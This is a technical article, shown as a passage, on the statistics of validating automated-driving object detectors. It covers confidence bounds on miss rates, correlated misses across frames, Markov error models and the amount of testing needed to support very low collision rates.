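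Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, among others, because its coverage is close to the stated level on average. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless coverage must never fall below the stated level. With 67 frames, for instance, even a test with no misses gives a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 0.076, so the limit is never too low when the true rate is under 0.076.

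A safety argument is one case where a guarantee is worth this waste, because too low a limit could put an unsafe detector on the road, while too high a limit leads to more testing. The Wilson interval has no such guarantee, although its upper limit is higher in this example.

### A test with no misses

If the detector misses nothing in n frames, the Wald formula gives a limit of zero however small the test was. The exact limit is the rate at which a test without misses would be just improbable enough. If α is the accepted chance of error, then:

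(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = α, so p = 1 − α<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ ln(1/α) / n

For a one-sided 95 percent bound, ln(1/0.05) is 3.0, so the limit is about 3/n, known as the rule of three. The numerator is 4.6 for 99 percent and 5.3 for 99.5 percent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, takes the rule from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

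With no misses in 67 frames, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.045 on the rate at 95 percent confidence, and the exact limit is 0.044. Salay and colleagues measured almost the same rate with three misses, so even a perfect result from 67 frames would only just have ruled out their rate at that confidence. At two-sided 99 percent confidence, the exact upper limit for a perfect result is 0.076.

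The rule also gives the smallest test that can support a claim. Showing a frame miss rate below 1 percent at one-sided 95 percent confidence takes 299 frames without a miss. A test that allows one miss needs 473 frames, two misses 628, and three 773.

The smallest test is a poor choice because a good detector will often fail it. A detector with a true frame miss rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, would get through 299 frames without a miss only 22 percent of the time. With 773 frames and up to three misses allowed, it would still pass less than half the time. If testers keep labeling more frames until a detector passes, every extra attempt gives a bad detector another chance to pass. The stated confidence holds only if they fix the number of frames in advance or use a method designed for checking the results repeatedly.

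### From the frame miss rate to the collision rate

The table shows how the choice of formula for crowded scenes affects the stopped-car result. Salay and colleagues published only the Wald result. The other rows come from putting a different limit into their binomial sum and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Formula | Limit with no misses in 67 frames | Limit with 3 misses | Crowded pattern rate (3 misses) | Total per approach | Distance per collision |
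|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald (published) | 0 | 0.110 | 0.002 | 1.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 5,000 km |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.076 | 0.154 | 0.037 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 310 km |
| Wilson | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.048 | 2.1 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 240 km |
| Poisson | 0.079 | 0.164 | 0.057 | 2.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 200 km |

With the exact limit, the frame miss rate is 40 percent higher than the published one, but the pattern rate is about 18 times higher. This is because the pattern requires at least 14 misses. The probability of 14 particular misses contains the factor p<sup>14</sup>, so a small change in p changes the pattern rate a lot.

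The pattern rate grows somewhat more slowly than the fourteenth power of p because the other 41 frames become less likely to be free of misses as p rises. Near p = 0.110, raising p by 1 percent raises the pattern rate by about 9 percent. A different scenario or tracker would change this sensitivity. If 5 misses were enough for a collision, the pattern rate would be much less sensitive to p.

The limit for the pattern rate holds with at least the same confidence as the limit for p, because the pattern rate always rises with p. But the binomial sum is steep, which widens the range of collision rates that the data allow. From the same 70 or 80 misses in 1,546 frames, Salay and colleagues' formula would have given one collision per 840,000 km if they had used the measured shares without any margin, and it gives one per 310 km with the exact limit for crowded scenes.

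The estimate also depends on whether the confidence bound is one-sided or two-sided. For the crowded scenes, switching from a two-sided to a one-sided 99 percent bound lowers the bound from 0.154 to 0.142 and raises the distance per collision from 310 km to about 590 km. A safety case that says only "99 percent confidence" therefore leaves this distance ambiguous by a factor of almost two.

The choice of formula hardly matters for the nominal scenes. The measured share of 0.052 in 1,479 frames corresponds to 77 misses, and the exact limit is 0.069 instead of 0.067. Using the exact limit raises the nominal pattern rate by about a third, from 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> to 1.55 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, which is negligible next to the contribution of the crowded scenes.

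### Combining bounds for several conditions

The stopped-car total depends on four upper limits, two for the frame miss rates and two for the shares of crowded and nominal scenes. The total is a valid upper bound if each limit is at least as high as the true value. By the union bound, or Bonferroni correction, the chance that at least one limit is too low can't exceed the sum of their individual chances, whether or not the errors are related. If each limit has 99 percent confidence, all four are therefore high enough at least 96 percent of the time.

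Salay and colleagues use one end of a two-sided interval for each limit. If the intervals were exact, each limit would have a 0.5 percent chance of being too low, and the total would be high enough at least 98 percent of the time. Wald limits do not guarantee this, since the limit for crowded scenes alone can be too low in 8 percent of tests. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that they need to treat confidence more systematically throughout their argument.

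To reach 99 percent confidence in the total, an analyst can allow each of the four limits a 0.25 percent chance of error. The exact limit for crowded scenes then rises from 0.154 to 0.166, the crowded pattern rate rises from 0.037 to 0.062, and the distance per collision falls to roughly 180 km.

Every additional condition loosens the bounds because it leaves each condition with fewer frames and a smaller share of the accepted chance of error. Suppose a detector missed nothing in 1,546 frames. The 99 percent bound for the whole set is 4.6/1,546, or 0.003. If the analyst divides the frames and the accepted chance of error equally among ten conditions, each condition has about 155 frames and a tenth of that chance. The bound for each condition, and for any weighted average of them, is then 6.9/155, or about 0.044, which is fifteen times as high.

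Most of that increase comes from having fewer frames, which accounts for a factor of ten. The stricter confidence level adds only a factor of 1.5 because it enters through a logarithm. Even with 1,024 conditions, the numerator for zero misses would rise only from 4.6 to 11.5. The main difficulty would be finding enough frames for each condition.

The combined bound is also more pessimistic than its stated confidence suggests, because it assumes that every rate is at its limit at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of rule-of-three bounds compounds when analysts combine them. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. The stopped-car total could mislead a developer in this way, because the exact limits raise crowded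 scenes' share of it from 89 to 99 percent without any new evidence that crowding causes misses.

When a test has no failures, a method from nuclear engineering avoids the loss from splitting. A reactor's protection system has to shut the reactor down in response to several kinds of incident. At the Sizewell B power station in Britain, for example, engineers ran 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claimed failure probability of one in a thousand. The method, from *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016), bounds the average failure probability over all kinds of incident directly.

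Let q<sub>i</sub> be the unknown failure probability for incidents of kind i, n<sub>i</sub> the number of tests and w<sub>i</sub> the share of such incidents in service. The probability of a test without failures is the product of all the terms (1 − q<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n<sub>i</sub></sup>. Bishop and Povyakalo consider every combination of failure probabilities for which this product is at least α, and look for the one with the highest average failure probability. A slightly cautious approximation of the result is:

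bound = ln(1/α) × the largest value of w<sub>i</sub> / n<sub>i</sub>

If the mix of tests matches the mix in service, every w<sub>i</sub>/n<sub>i</sub> equals one over the total number of tests, and the bound is the same as for the undivided set. In the example with ten conditions, it would be 0.003 instead of 0.044. The separate bounds are looser because they allow all ten rates to be high at once, even though a test without misses would then have been extremely unlikely.

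This method would work for a test in which each trial is a whole approach and no approach contained the hazardous pattern. It doesn't fit the stopped-car calculation, because the detector missed cars and the pattern rate isn't a simple average of frame miss rates.

### Dividing a labelling budget

Labelling is expensive, so developers have to choose which frames to label. One option is to match the mix of situations the detector meets in service. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, recommends this for detectors that search railway tracks for obstacles. He proposes that testers draw test cases at random from a statistical model of the railway's operating conditions, so that common situations appear more often than rare ones.

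Testers don't have to match the mix, as Wiesbrock notes, because they can instead weight their results by how common each condition is in service. Matching the mix also leaves few frames for rare conditions, as happened with the crowded scenes. The next table shows how additional crowded frames would affect the stopped-car estimate, assuming the detector keeps missing 3 cars in every 67 frames. It uses exact limits for the miss rates in both conditions.

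| Crowded frames | Misses | Upper limit | Crowded pattern rate | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 3 | 0.154 | 3.7 × 10<sup>−2</sup> | 310 km |
| 134 | 6 | 0.113 | 2.6 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 4,000 km |
| 268 | 12 | 0.088 | 2.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 20,000 km |
| 670 | 30 | 0.070 | 1.8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 31,500 km |

The first 67 additional crowded frames increase the distance almost thirteenfold. Beyond a few hundred, more crowded frames add little, because the nominal scenes alone limit the distance to about 33,000 km. Putting the same effort into nominal frames at the start would have left the distance at 310 km.

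To plan a budget this way, a developer can estimate the miss rates from a small first test, calculate how much 100 more frames of each condition would lower the total, and assign those frames to the condition where they would lower it most. Repeating the calculation eventually spreads the budget over several conditions. The developer should finalize the plan before the main test begins and use new frames for that test.

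How often each condition occurs in service is often uncertain too, and a rare condition can turn out to be more common than expected. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 failure-free tests of five kinds of incident, including only six tests of the rarest kind. If the test mix matches the mix in service, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001. If the rarest kind actually makes up 10.2 percent of incidents instead of 0.2 percent, the bound is 0.040. Another 300 tests of that kind would have kept the bound to 0.0022. With 300 more tests of each kind, it would have stayed at 0.001 whichever kind became ten percentage points more common.

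For a system of several components, the best test plan also depends on how the components work together. *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) uses linear programming to find how to divide failure-free tests among the components to get the lowest bound for the whole system.

### Choosing a threshold and carrying it into another condition

Developers also use recorded data to choose settings, such as the detector's confidence threshold, which can make the bound too low. If they try 20 thresholds on the same frames and calculate a 99 percent bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 20 percent. If they then pick the threshold with the best result, they may well pick one whose bound is too low.

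*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this problem by treating the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests. The developer first sets a limit for the error rate and lists candidate thresholds. For each threshold, the method starts from the hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds the limit. It then calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the observed errors would be if that were true, and accepts the threshold only if the p-value is small enough.

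The Bonferroni correction can account for the number of candidate thresholds by dividing the accepted chance of error among them. Fixed-sequence testing instead uses the full accepted chance of error for each test. The developer puts the candidates in order before seeing the data, starts with the most promising, and stops at the first one that fails. An unsafe threshold can be accepted only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, so the chance of accepting any unsafe threshold is no greater than the chance of error allowed for that one test.

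For a count of misses, the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. With 3 misses in 67 frames and a limit of 0.110, it is 0.054. For error rates that are averages of shares, such as the share of each frame's detections that are false, Angelopoulos and colleagues use a more general formula that works for any values between 0 and 1. It is more conservative and would give about 0.15 in the same example.

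The guarantee applies only to data like those used to choose the threshold. In their October 2026 study, Patel and Jung tested whether it still holds under triggering conditions such as rain or long distance. They combined four copies of a lidar detector, measured how much the copies disagreed about each car, and rejected the detections with too much disagreement. They aimed to keep the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames, at or below a set maximum.

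One study used Learn then Test to choose a threshold under one condition, then applied it unchanged under a second condition and calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there. The target is "applicable" under the second condition if the whole interval is below the limit, "not applicable" if the whole interval is above it, and "not determined" if the limit lies inside the interval.

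Showing that a 1 percent limit is met takes at least 299 independent units to choose the threshold and 368 to test it, even if none of them contains a wrong detection. With a limit of 0.1 percent, choosing the threshold takes 2,995. When Patel and Jung counted each frame as a unit, the test reached a decision in 168 of 240 cases. Several thresholds chosen at short range or in clear weather were not applicable at long range or in rain, although the rain results occurred only at limits looser than their 1 percent target. Patel and Jung consider it necessary to count each recorded drive or scene as one unit, because its frames resemble one another. When they did so, the test reached a decision in only 5 of the 240 cases. In all five, the threshold was applicable at a limit of 10 percent.

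These results concern wrong detections, and a detector can meet a limit on those by missing more objects. A threshold that rejected every detection would meet it. At the 1 percent limit, the applicable transferred thresholds kept no more than 29 percent of the correct detections, so the planner would not have received detections of the other cars.

Patel and Jung therefore propose a second target, a minimum share of labelled cars that must reach the planner. The three possible outcomes, the minimum numbers of units and the division of the accepted error carry over to it. The measured results don't, because rain could affect misses and wrong detections differently. Testing should also start with the most lenient threshold instead of the strictest, because this target limits misses rather than wrong detections. Learn then Test can control both error rates together, and Angelopoulos and colleagues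 applied it to an image-based detector with simultaneous guarantees for recall and two other measures.

Suppose such a test is applied to misses in the stopped-car data, with a target frame miss rate of at most 0.067, the published limit for nominal scenes. For crowded scenes, the exact 99 percent interval runs from 0.005 to 0.154, so the result is "not determined". The result could not have been "applicable" even if the detector had missed nothing in the 67 crowded frames, because the upper limit would still have been 0.076. At this confidence level, an "applicable" result would have required at least 77 crowded frames, all without a miss.

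## What changes when misses come in runs?

A detector that misses a dark car in one frame will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later, because neither the car nor the light has changed. The stopped-car calculation assumes that frames are independent. When misses come in runs, this assumption causes two errors. First, the test contains less information than its number of frames suggests, so the upper bound on the frame miss rate is too low. Second, long runs of misses are more likely than the binomial sum assumes, so the sum underestimates the pattern rate for a given frame miss rate. The second error can be much larger than the first.

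### Why neighbouring frames resemble each other

*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) sorts the causes of sensor errors by how long they last. The effect of a poorly reflecting object, a strong gust of rain or a low sun that blinds an optical sensor often lasts a few seconds. That covers many measurement cycles, so after an error in one cycle, an error in the next is more likely. General weather conditions last for minutes or hours, and the paper treats them as a change in the error rate. An approach to a stopped car takes only 5.5 seconds, so the car's paint and shape and the angle of the sun stay the same through all 55 frames.

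Runs can appear even if the detector misses each individual car at random. Suppose it misses ordinary cars in 1 percent of frames and dark cars in 60 percent. For a tester who doesn't record colour, one miss is a sign that the car is dark and that more misses will follow. Listing dark cars as an operating condition removes this dependence, but any cause that isn't listed will still produce unexplained runs.

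Rain is harder to classify as a cause of independent or dependent errors. Salay and colleagues describe a vehicle that misjudges an oncoming car's position while waiting to turn left. They suggest that errors caused by precipitation can be treated as independent between frames, but errors caused by the oncoming car's reflective surface can't, because the surface stays the same. But Berk and colleagues name gusts of rain as a cause of dependence. Both can be right, since the drops in a laser's path change from scan to scan while a gust lasts for many scans.

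For some objects, misses are far from independent between frames. In one nuScenes scene, Kaul and colleagues found a car directly ahead that the system had missed for 38 frames, which is nearly the whole 20-second scene at two scored frames a second. If misses were independent, even a frame miss rate of 50 percent would give a probability of only 0.5<sup>38</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>−12</sup>, of missing a given car 38 times in a row.

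Misses in successive frames are only partly dependent, so a real detector falls somewhere between one whose misses are independent and one that finds a given car in every frame or in none. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that neural networks often detect an object inconsistently across successive frames, even when little has moved.

### What a group of similar frames is worth

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Suppose a test has n frames in groups of m, where each group shows one car, and let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two frames in a group. With a frame miss rate of p, the variance of the number of misses in a group is:

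variance = m × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for independent frames. The brackets add the covariance of each frame with the m − 1 others. Because the variance is larger by this factor, the whole test is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent frames:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The nominal scenes in the stopped-car example had 1,479 frames. Salay and colleagues don't report how the frames were grouped or how correlated the misses were, so the values used here are invented. If the frames came in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.5, the factor would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the frames would be worth about 270 independent ones. At that correlation, a detector that missed the car in one frame would miss it in any other given frame of the group with a probability of about 0.53, compared with 0.052 on average.

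At the measured miss rate, 269 independent frames would contain 14 misses, and the exact limit would be 0.097 instead of 0.069. With that limit, the binomial sum gives a nominal pattern rate of 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, about 40 times the rate for 1,479 independent frames. Collisions in nominal scenes alone could then be as frequent as one per 850 km, instead of one per 33,000 km.

With the same grouping, the 67 frames of crowded scenes would give only about as much information as 12 independent frames. Even if the detector had missed nothing in 12 independent frames, the upper limit on its miss rate would be 0.36. At that rate, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about 96 percent, so the test would put practically no limit on the pattern rate.

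A weak correlation in a large group can raise the factor as much as a strong one in a small group. The KITTI validation data used by Patel and Jung contain 3,769 frames from 45 drives, or about 84 per drive. If frames from the same drive had a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because they share a street and the weather, the factor would be 5.1.

Testers can estimate how much runs of misses increase the variance by comparing miss rates across groups of frames. If frames were independent and the miss rate were 0.052, the rates for groups of 10 frames would have a standard deviation of about 0.07. A standard deviation of 0.165 would mean that the variance is 5.5 times as large. This estimate requires many groups, and a few rare cars that the detector always misses may not appear in any of them.

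The formula also assumes that every pair of frames in a group has the same correlation. In a long recording, the correlation usually falls as frames get further apart. If it is multiplied by r for each additional frame of separation, a long recording of n frames gives about as much information as n × (1 − r) / (1 + r) independent frames. If r is 0.9, a single recording of 1,479 frames would be equivalent to about 78 independent frames.

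### Counting encounters and resampling drives

Testers can avoid estimating a correlation by counting larger units. They can count each encounter with an object once and record whether the detector produced the hazardous pattern. Encounters can still resemble one another, for example when a test vehicle passes the same parked lorry every morning or meets several cars in the same glare. In that case, testers should use the whole drive as the unit.

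When errors last several frames, the tester also needs a rule for where one event ends and the next begins. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which evaluates software that warns of collisions, treats each run of consecutive hazardous frames as one episode. Its three-second prediction windows overlap, so a single dangerous situation would otherwise count several times. For misses, the rule has to suit the tracker, because two long gaps separated by one detection may affect braking as a single event.

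Counting events rather than frames shows how small some datasets are. According to the study, 50 minutes of nuScenes validation driving is too short to establish a rate as low as one false alarm per hour. By the rule of three, 50 minutes without an event gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3.6 events per hour, however many frames the recordings contain.

In their strictest analysis, Patel and Jung averaged the frames of each recorded sequence into a single value. This left 67 nuScenes test scenes in each data split, only 9 to 12 of them rainy. Even a perfect result in 12 rainy scenes can't bring a one-sided 95 percent upper bound below 22 percent. The scenes may not be fully independent either, since some are cut from the same continuous recording and share a vehicle, day and weather. Averaging over sequences also weights short and long drives equally, so the result equals the frame miss rate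 only if drive length is unrelated to performance.

The choice of unit also affects how testers separate the data for choosing a threshold from the data for checking it. If they divide frames at random, nearly identical neighbours end up on both sides. Patel and Jung point out that ISO/PAS 8800 lists such a split between training and test data as a lack of independence. They checked each threshold under the same condition for which they had chosen it. On nuScenes, the limit was exceeded in none of 112 checks when they divided frames at random, and in 5 of 113 when they divided whole sequences. Both results are within the 7.5 percent that their method allows, but the zero is weak evidence because the two sets of frames were so alike.

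Testers can keep the frame miss rate as their measure by resampling whole drives. From a test of 45 drives, a computer draws 45 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the miss rate across all their frames. It repeats this thousands of times, and the 99th percentile of the results is an approximate upper bound on the miss rate. Resampling whole drives keeps runs of misses intact, so testers don't need to model how frames within a drive depend on each other.

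Resampling works poorly for rare events. If one drive in 45 contained a hazardous pattern, resampling would put the 99 percent upper limit for the share of such drives at 4 in 45, or 0.089, whereas the exact one-sided bound is 0.139. If no drive contained one, every resample would give zero, so the limit would also be zero, as with the Wald formula. The exact formula, with drives as trials, is safer for rare patterns.

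### One frame miss rate, three pattern rates

Better counting corrects the bound on the frame miss rate, but it doesn't show how the misses are arranged. If the true frame miss rate equals the published limit for nominal scenes, 0.067, and an approach lasts 55 frames, the probability of at least 14 misses depends almost entirely on how strongly misses in different frames are related.

| How the misses are arranged | Probability of at least 14 misses | Distance per collision |
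|---|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 43,000 km |
| Each car always missed or never missed | 0.067 | 7.5 km |
| Worst possible arrangement | 0.26 | 1.9 km |

Salay and colleagues published only the first probability. The other two, and all the distances, are new calculations that use their inputs and assume a stopped car every 500 m and a collision after every pattern.

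The independent figure sums the binomial probabilities of 14 to 55 misses. In the second row, the detector misses the same 6.7 percent of cars in all 55 frames and detects the rest in every frame. Its frame miss rate is still 0.067, but 6.7 percent of approaches now contain the pattern.

The last figure follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that is never negative can be far above its average. An approach contains 55 × 0.067 = 3.685 misses on average, whatever the dependence. If a share q of approaches has at least 14 misses, those approaches alone contribute at least 14 × q to the average. Therefore:

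14 × q ≤ 3.685, so q ≤ 0.263

A detector would reach this limit if it missed the car in exactly 14 frames in 26.3 percent of approaches and in none of the others. With the same frame miss rate, it could also produce no hazardous patterns, if it missed three or four scattered frames in every approach. The frame miss rate alone is therefore consistent with hazardous patterns in anywhere from 0 to 26.3 percent of approaches.

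The pattern of 14 misses anywhere in the approach includes many harmless sequences, so it might seem to leave a margin for dependence. The probability of an unbroken run shows how this margin works. A run of at least 14 can start in the first frame, or in one of the next 41 frames after a detection. Under independence, its probability is:

0.067<sup>14</sup> × [1 + 41 × (1 − 0.067)] = 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup>

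This figure, also a new calculation, is about eight billion times smaller than the binomial result. If frames were independent, nearly all the patterns would therefore consist of scattered misses that the tracker bridges, and treating every pattern as a collision would greatly overstate the risk. But if the detector always misses certain cars, every pattern is a real failure to brake, so that overestimate disappears as the pattern rate rises.

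Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for "typical" cars, but expect a detector that misses an unusual car once to miss it in all later frames. They propose a separate formula for unusual cars as future work. Even one such car in 87,000 would double the nominal pattern rate.

Dependence also changes how much the bound on the frame miss rate matters. Raising the bound from 0.067 to 0.097 multiplies the pattern rate by about 50 if frames are independent, but by only 1.4 if each car is either always or never missed. Collecting more separate frames would then do little to lower the estimate, because most of the uncertainty would be about the runs.

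### Separate rates for longer runs

Berk and colleagues handle dependence between measurement cycles by giving runs of errors of different lengths their own rates. Their model covers one sensor, before its data is fused with others, and combines all errors the analyst judges safety-relevant, including misses, phantom objects and wrong positions. In the simplest version, each cycle either contains such an error or doesn't, and the number of errors over a long period follows a Poisson distribution. That requires independent cycles and a constant error rate, and they say environment sensors meet neither requirement.

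They therefore define λ<sub>1</sub> as the rate of runs with at least one error, λ<sub>2</sub> as the rate of runs with at least two in a row, and so on. Each rate follows from the one before:

λ<sub>j</sub> = λ<sub>j−1</sub> × P(another error | j − 1 errors in a row so far)

The first rate is the probability that a cycle is free of errors and the next one is not, divided by the cycle time. The conditional probabilities account for all the dependence between errors within a run. If only runs of at least j errors are dangerous, the analyst can count each such run as one event and estimate λ<sub>j</sub>. If these runs are rare, the numbers of them in separate long periods are approximately independent, so the Poisson distribution applies again.

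In the stopped-car example, suppose the frame miss rate is 0.067 and each miss is followed by another half the time. A new run then starts in 0.067 × 0.5 = 0.0335 of frames, so λ<sub>1</sub> is 0.335 per second. To reach 14 misses, a run must continue 13 more times, each with a probability of 0.5, so λ<sub>14</sub> is 0.335 × 0.5<sup>13</sup>, or 4.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per second. A run of at least 14 misses therefore occurs on average once every 6.8 hours spent behind a stopped car.

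The conditional probability of another miss can change as a run gets longer. Suppose that the detector misses one car in 1,000 in every frame and misses each of the others in 6.6 percent of frames, independently from frame to frame. At the start of an approach, the probability of another miss is 8 percent after one miss, 24 percent after two, 79 percent after three and 98 percent after four. It rises because each miss makes it more likely that the car is one the detector always misses. Berk and colleagues' model can represent this rise, but estimating it requires data on long runs. They note that the rates for longer runs are harder to learn because there are fewer examples.

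Their rates cover only consecutive errors. Two runs of 13 misses separated by one detection can also cause a collision with the stopped car, but λ<sub>14</sub> does not include them. An analyst using this model for the stopped car would also have to count such interrupted runs.

To account for the slower changes, they average the error rates for sun, rain, snow and cloud, weighted by how often each occurs. Their synthetic case study assumes 65 percent sun, 15 percent rain, 5 percent snow and 15 percent cloud, and a target of at most one safety-relevant error per 10 million hours. Their Bayesian test plan requires 19.2 million hours without an error, or almost 2,200 years of continuous driving by one vehicle. Those hours include 2.88 million in rain and 0.96 million in snow.

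The case study gives no values for the dependence between cycles. It starts from the rate of whichever run length the analyst chooses, so the required test is equally long for single errors and for runs of 14. Counting runs helps a developer only because a good sensor produces fewer runs and is more likely to pass. The study calculates the effect of dependence between several sensors, but that is a separate problem.

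### Markov chains and learned error models

A two-state Markov chain is the simplest full model of a sequence of misses. The states are "detected" and "missed", and the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. It is a special case of Berk and colleagues' model in which a long run is no more likely to continue than a short one. If a is the probability that another miss follows a miss, the average run lasts 1 / (1 − a) frames, and the probability of at least 14 misses in a row during the approach is approximately:

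0.067 × a<sup>13</sup> × [1 + 41 × (1 − a)]

The next table shows this formula's results with the frame miss rate fixed at 0.067. The distances are again based on the assumption that every such run causes a collision.

| Average length of a run | Probability of another miss | Probability of 14 in a row | Distance per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 frames (independent) | 0.067 | 1.4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 3.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> km |
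| 2 frames | 0.5 | 1.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 2,800 km |
| 5 frames | 0.8 | 0.034 | 15 km |
| 10 frames | 0.9 | 0.087 | 6 km |
| Whole approach | 1 | 0.067 | 7.5 km |

Even if runs of misses average only two frames, 14 consecutive misses have a higher probability than the published calculation gives for 14 misses in any order. Longer runs don't always increase the risk. For the same total number of misses, runs of about 10 frames are more dangerous than missing a few cars completely, because the misses are spread over more approaches.

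Piazzoni and colleagues fitted chains of this kind to Apollo's perception software, using nuScenes recordings. They divided the surroundings into 30-degree sectors and rings 10 m deep, and distinguished four levels of visibility. They fitted a separate chain for each combination of sector, ring and visibility level, estimating its probabilities by counting how often objects changed between detected and missed. A car's chance of being missed can therefore fall as the vehicle approaches it, which the binomial sum does not allow.

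The division creates 240 combinations within 50 m, and many of them contain few objects. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore use statistical smoothing, which pulls a poorly covered zone's probabilities towards those of its neighbours. A zone with no data gets the average of its neighbours. Smoothing is reasonable for distance, but it can't supply data on a rare kind of car that never appeared in the recordings.

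The nuScenes scenes are labelled only twice a second, which is a problem for the stopped-car scenario. A 5.5-second approach has about 11 labelled frames, and the half-second interruption that causes a collision fits between two of them. Converting the fitted probabilities to ten frames a second requires assuming that the chain also holds at that rate. A correlation of 0.5 between results half a second apart would then mean 0.87 between neighbouring frames. The matching rule was also loose, counting an object as detected if the reported position was up to 10 m away.

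In 500 simulated runs using the model for the camera alone, the vehicle came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian 99.2 percent of the time. This never happened with lidar, alone or combined with other sensors. The researchers found that the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often but put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so this result is little evidence about runs of misses. They explain that fully validating a model based on real data would require physical tests, to check that the vehicle behaves the same way with the real perception system.

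A more basic weakness of the two-state chain is that it doesn't account for lasting differences between cars. For the earlier detector that always misses one car in 1,000, a chain fitted to all cars together would put the probability of another miss at 8 percent, and that of 14 in a row at about 10<sup>−14</sup>. The true probability of 14 in a row is 10<sup>−3</sup>. To give a safe estimate, a sequence model therefore also needs a state or variable for properties that stay with a car, such as its shape or reflectance.

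More flexible models can include such properties. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) notes that many perception error models are sequential and some use modern machine learning. Earlier examples in Piazzoni and colleagues' survey include recurrent neural networks and a hidden Markov model, but most of the models they list relied on private datasets, so other researchers can't compare them directly.

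*EMPERROR* (2024) trains a generative model to imitate a particular detector, given the other objects in the scene. Its simplest baseline drops detections at random, using one miss rate per object class. The learned model reproduced the detector's errors more closely on every measure reported, including errors in position, orientation and velocity. Those errors don't depend on how long an object stays missed, so a model could do well on all the measures and still produce too few long runs of misses.

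To fit and check a model for the stopped car, the tester would need labels at the detector's full frame rate, with an ID linking each car's frames from first sight to the end of the encounter. The recordings should cover many cars and conditions, and the tester should set some drives aside for checking the model. The most useful check would compare the distribution of run lengths in those drives with the model's, especially the share of approaches with at least 14 misses. Agreement on short runs isn't enough, because short runs in the example of one car in 1,000 are almost the same as those of a detector with independent misses.

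Labeling one frame from each of many encounters is the most efficient way to measure the frame miss rate, because those frames are nearly independent, but it gives no information about runs of misses. Measuring both requires many encounters, with every frame labeled in at least some of them.

### Measuring the pattern rate directly

With data from complete encounters, the tester can skip the sequence model and count how many encounters contain the hazardous pattern. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose estimating the pattern's probability by testing, separately for each combination of scenario and operating conditions. For their simulated vehicle, the tester would count approaches with at least 24 misses in 56 frames. The tester doesn't have to assume anything about how misses within an approach depend on each other, because each approach counts once.

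The drawback is the amount of data needed. Supporting the published stopped-car total of 9.98 × 10<sup>−5</sup> at one-sided 99 percent confidence would take about 46,000 independent approaches with no hazardous pattern of misses. At 55 frames each, that is 2.5 million frames, compared with 1,546 in the published test. The vehicle would have to drive 23,000 km if there were a stopped car every 500 m, or 230,000 km if there were one at every tenth intersection.

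A much smaller test would still be worthwhile. If 1,000 independent approaches contained no pattern, the 99 percent upper bound would be 0.0046. That is far above the published total and allows up to one collision per 110 km, but it is 57 times lower than the upper bound of 0.26 obtained from the frame miss rate alone. Finding no pattern would also rule out the case in which all the misses fall on cars that the detector never finds, because such a detector would produce about 67 patterns in 1,000 approaches.

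Software could do much of the labelling. The tester needs labels only for the car ahead, and a detector that misses it at 30 m may find it at 10 m. Software can then trace the car back through the recording and mark the earlier frames in which the detector missed it. *Failing to Learn* uses a related method, in which a tracker carries earlier detections forward to estimate where the detector has missed an object.

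Neither method finds a car that the detector never reports, which is the most dangerous case. When a human is driving, a reviewer can look for these cars by checking the recording wherever the driver brakes to a stop and the detector lists nothing ahead. Many of these stops will be for traffic lights and stop signs, but checking them takes far less work than labelling 2.5 million frames.

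## How much testing does a very low rate need, and can earlier evidence shorten it?

Supporting the published stopped-car total would take about 46,000 recorded approaches without a hazardous pattern, and that total still allows a collision every 5,000 km. A vehicle on public roads has to collide far less often. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, base their target on German traffic, which killed 4.0 people per billion kilometres in 2019. The average driver therefore covers at least 250 million km per fatal accident. If an automated car has to be ten times as safe, and perception errors are allowed to cause half of its fatal accidents, they may cause one per 5 billion km, which at 50 km/h is a rate of 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour.

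### From the target to the length of the test

By the rule of three, showing that the failure rate is below 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour at 95 percent confidence takes 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours without a failure. One car driving day and night would take 34,000 years, and a thousand cars would take 34 years.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that an example in ISO 21448 applies the same calculation to emergency braking. If a hazardous event occurs before the test ends, the vehicle has failed, and the developer may have to modify it and start again instead of extending the test.

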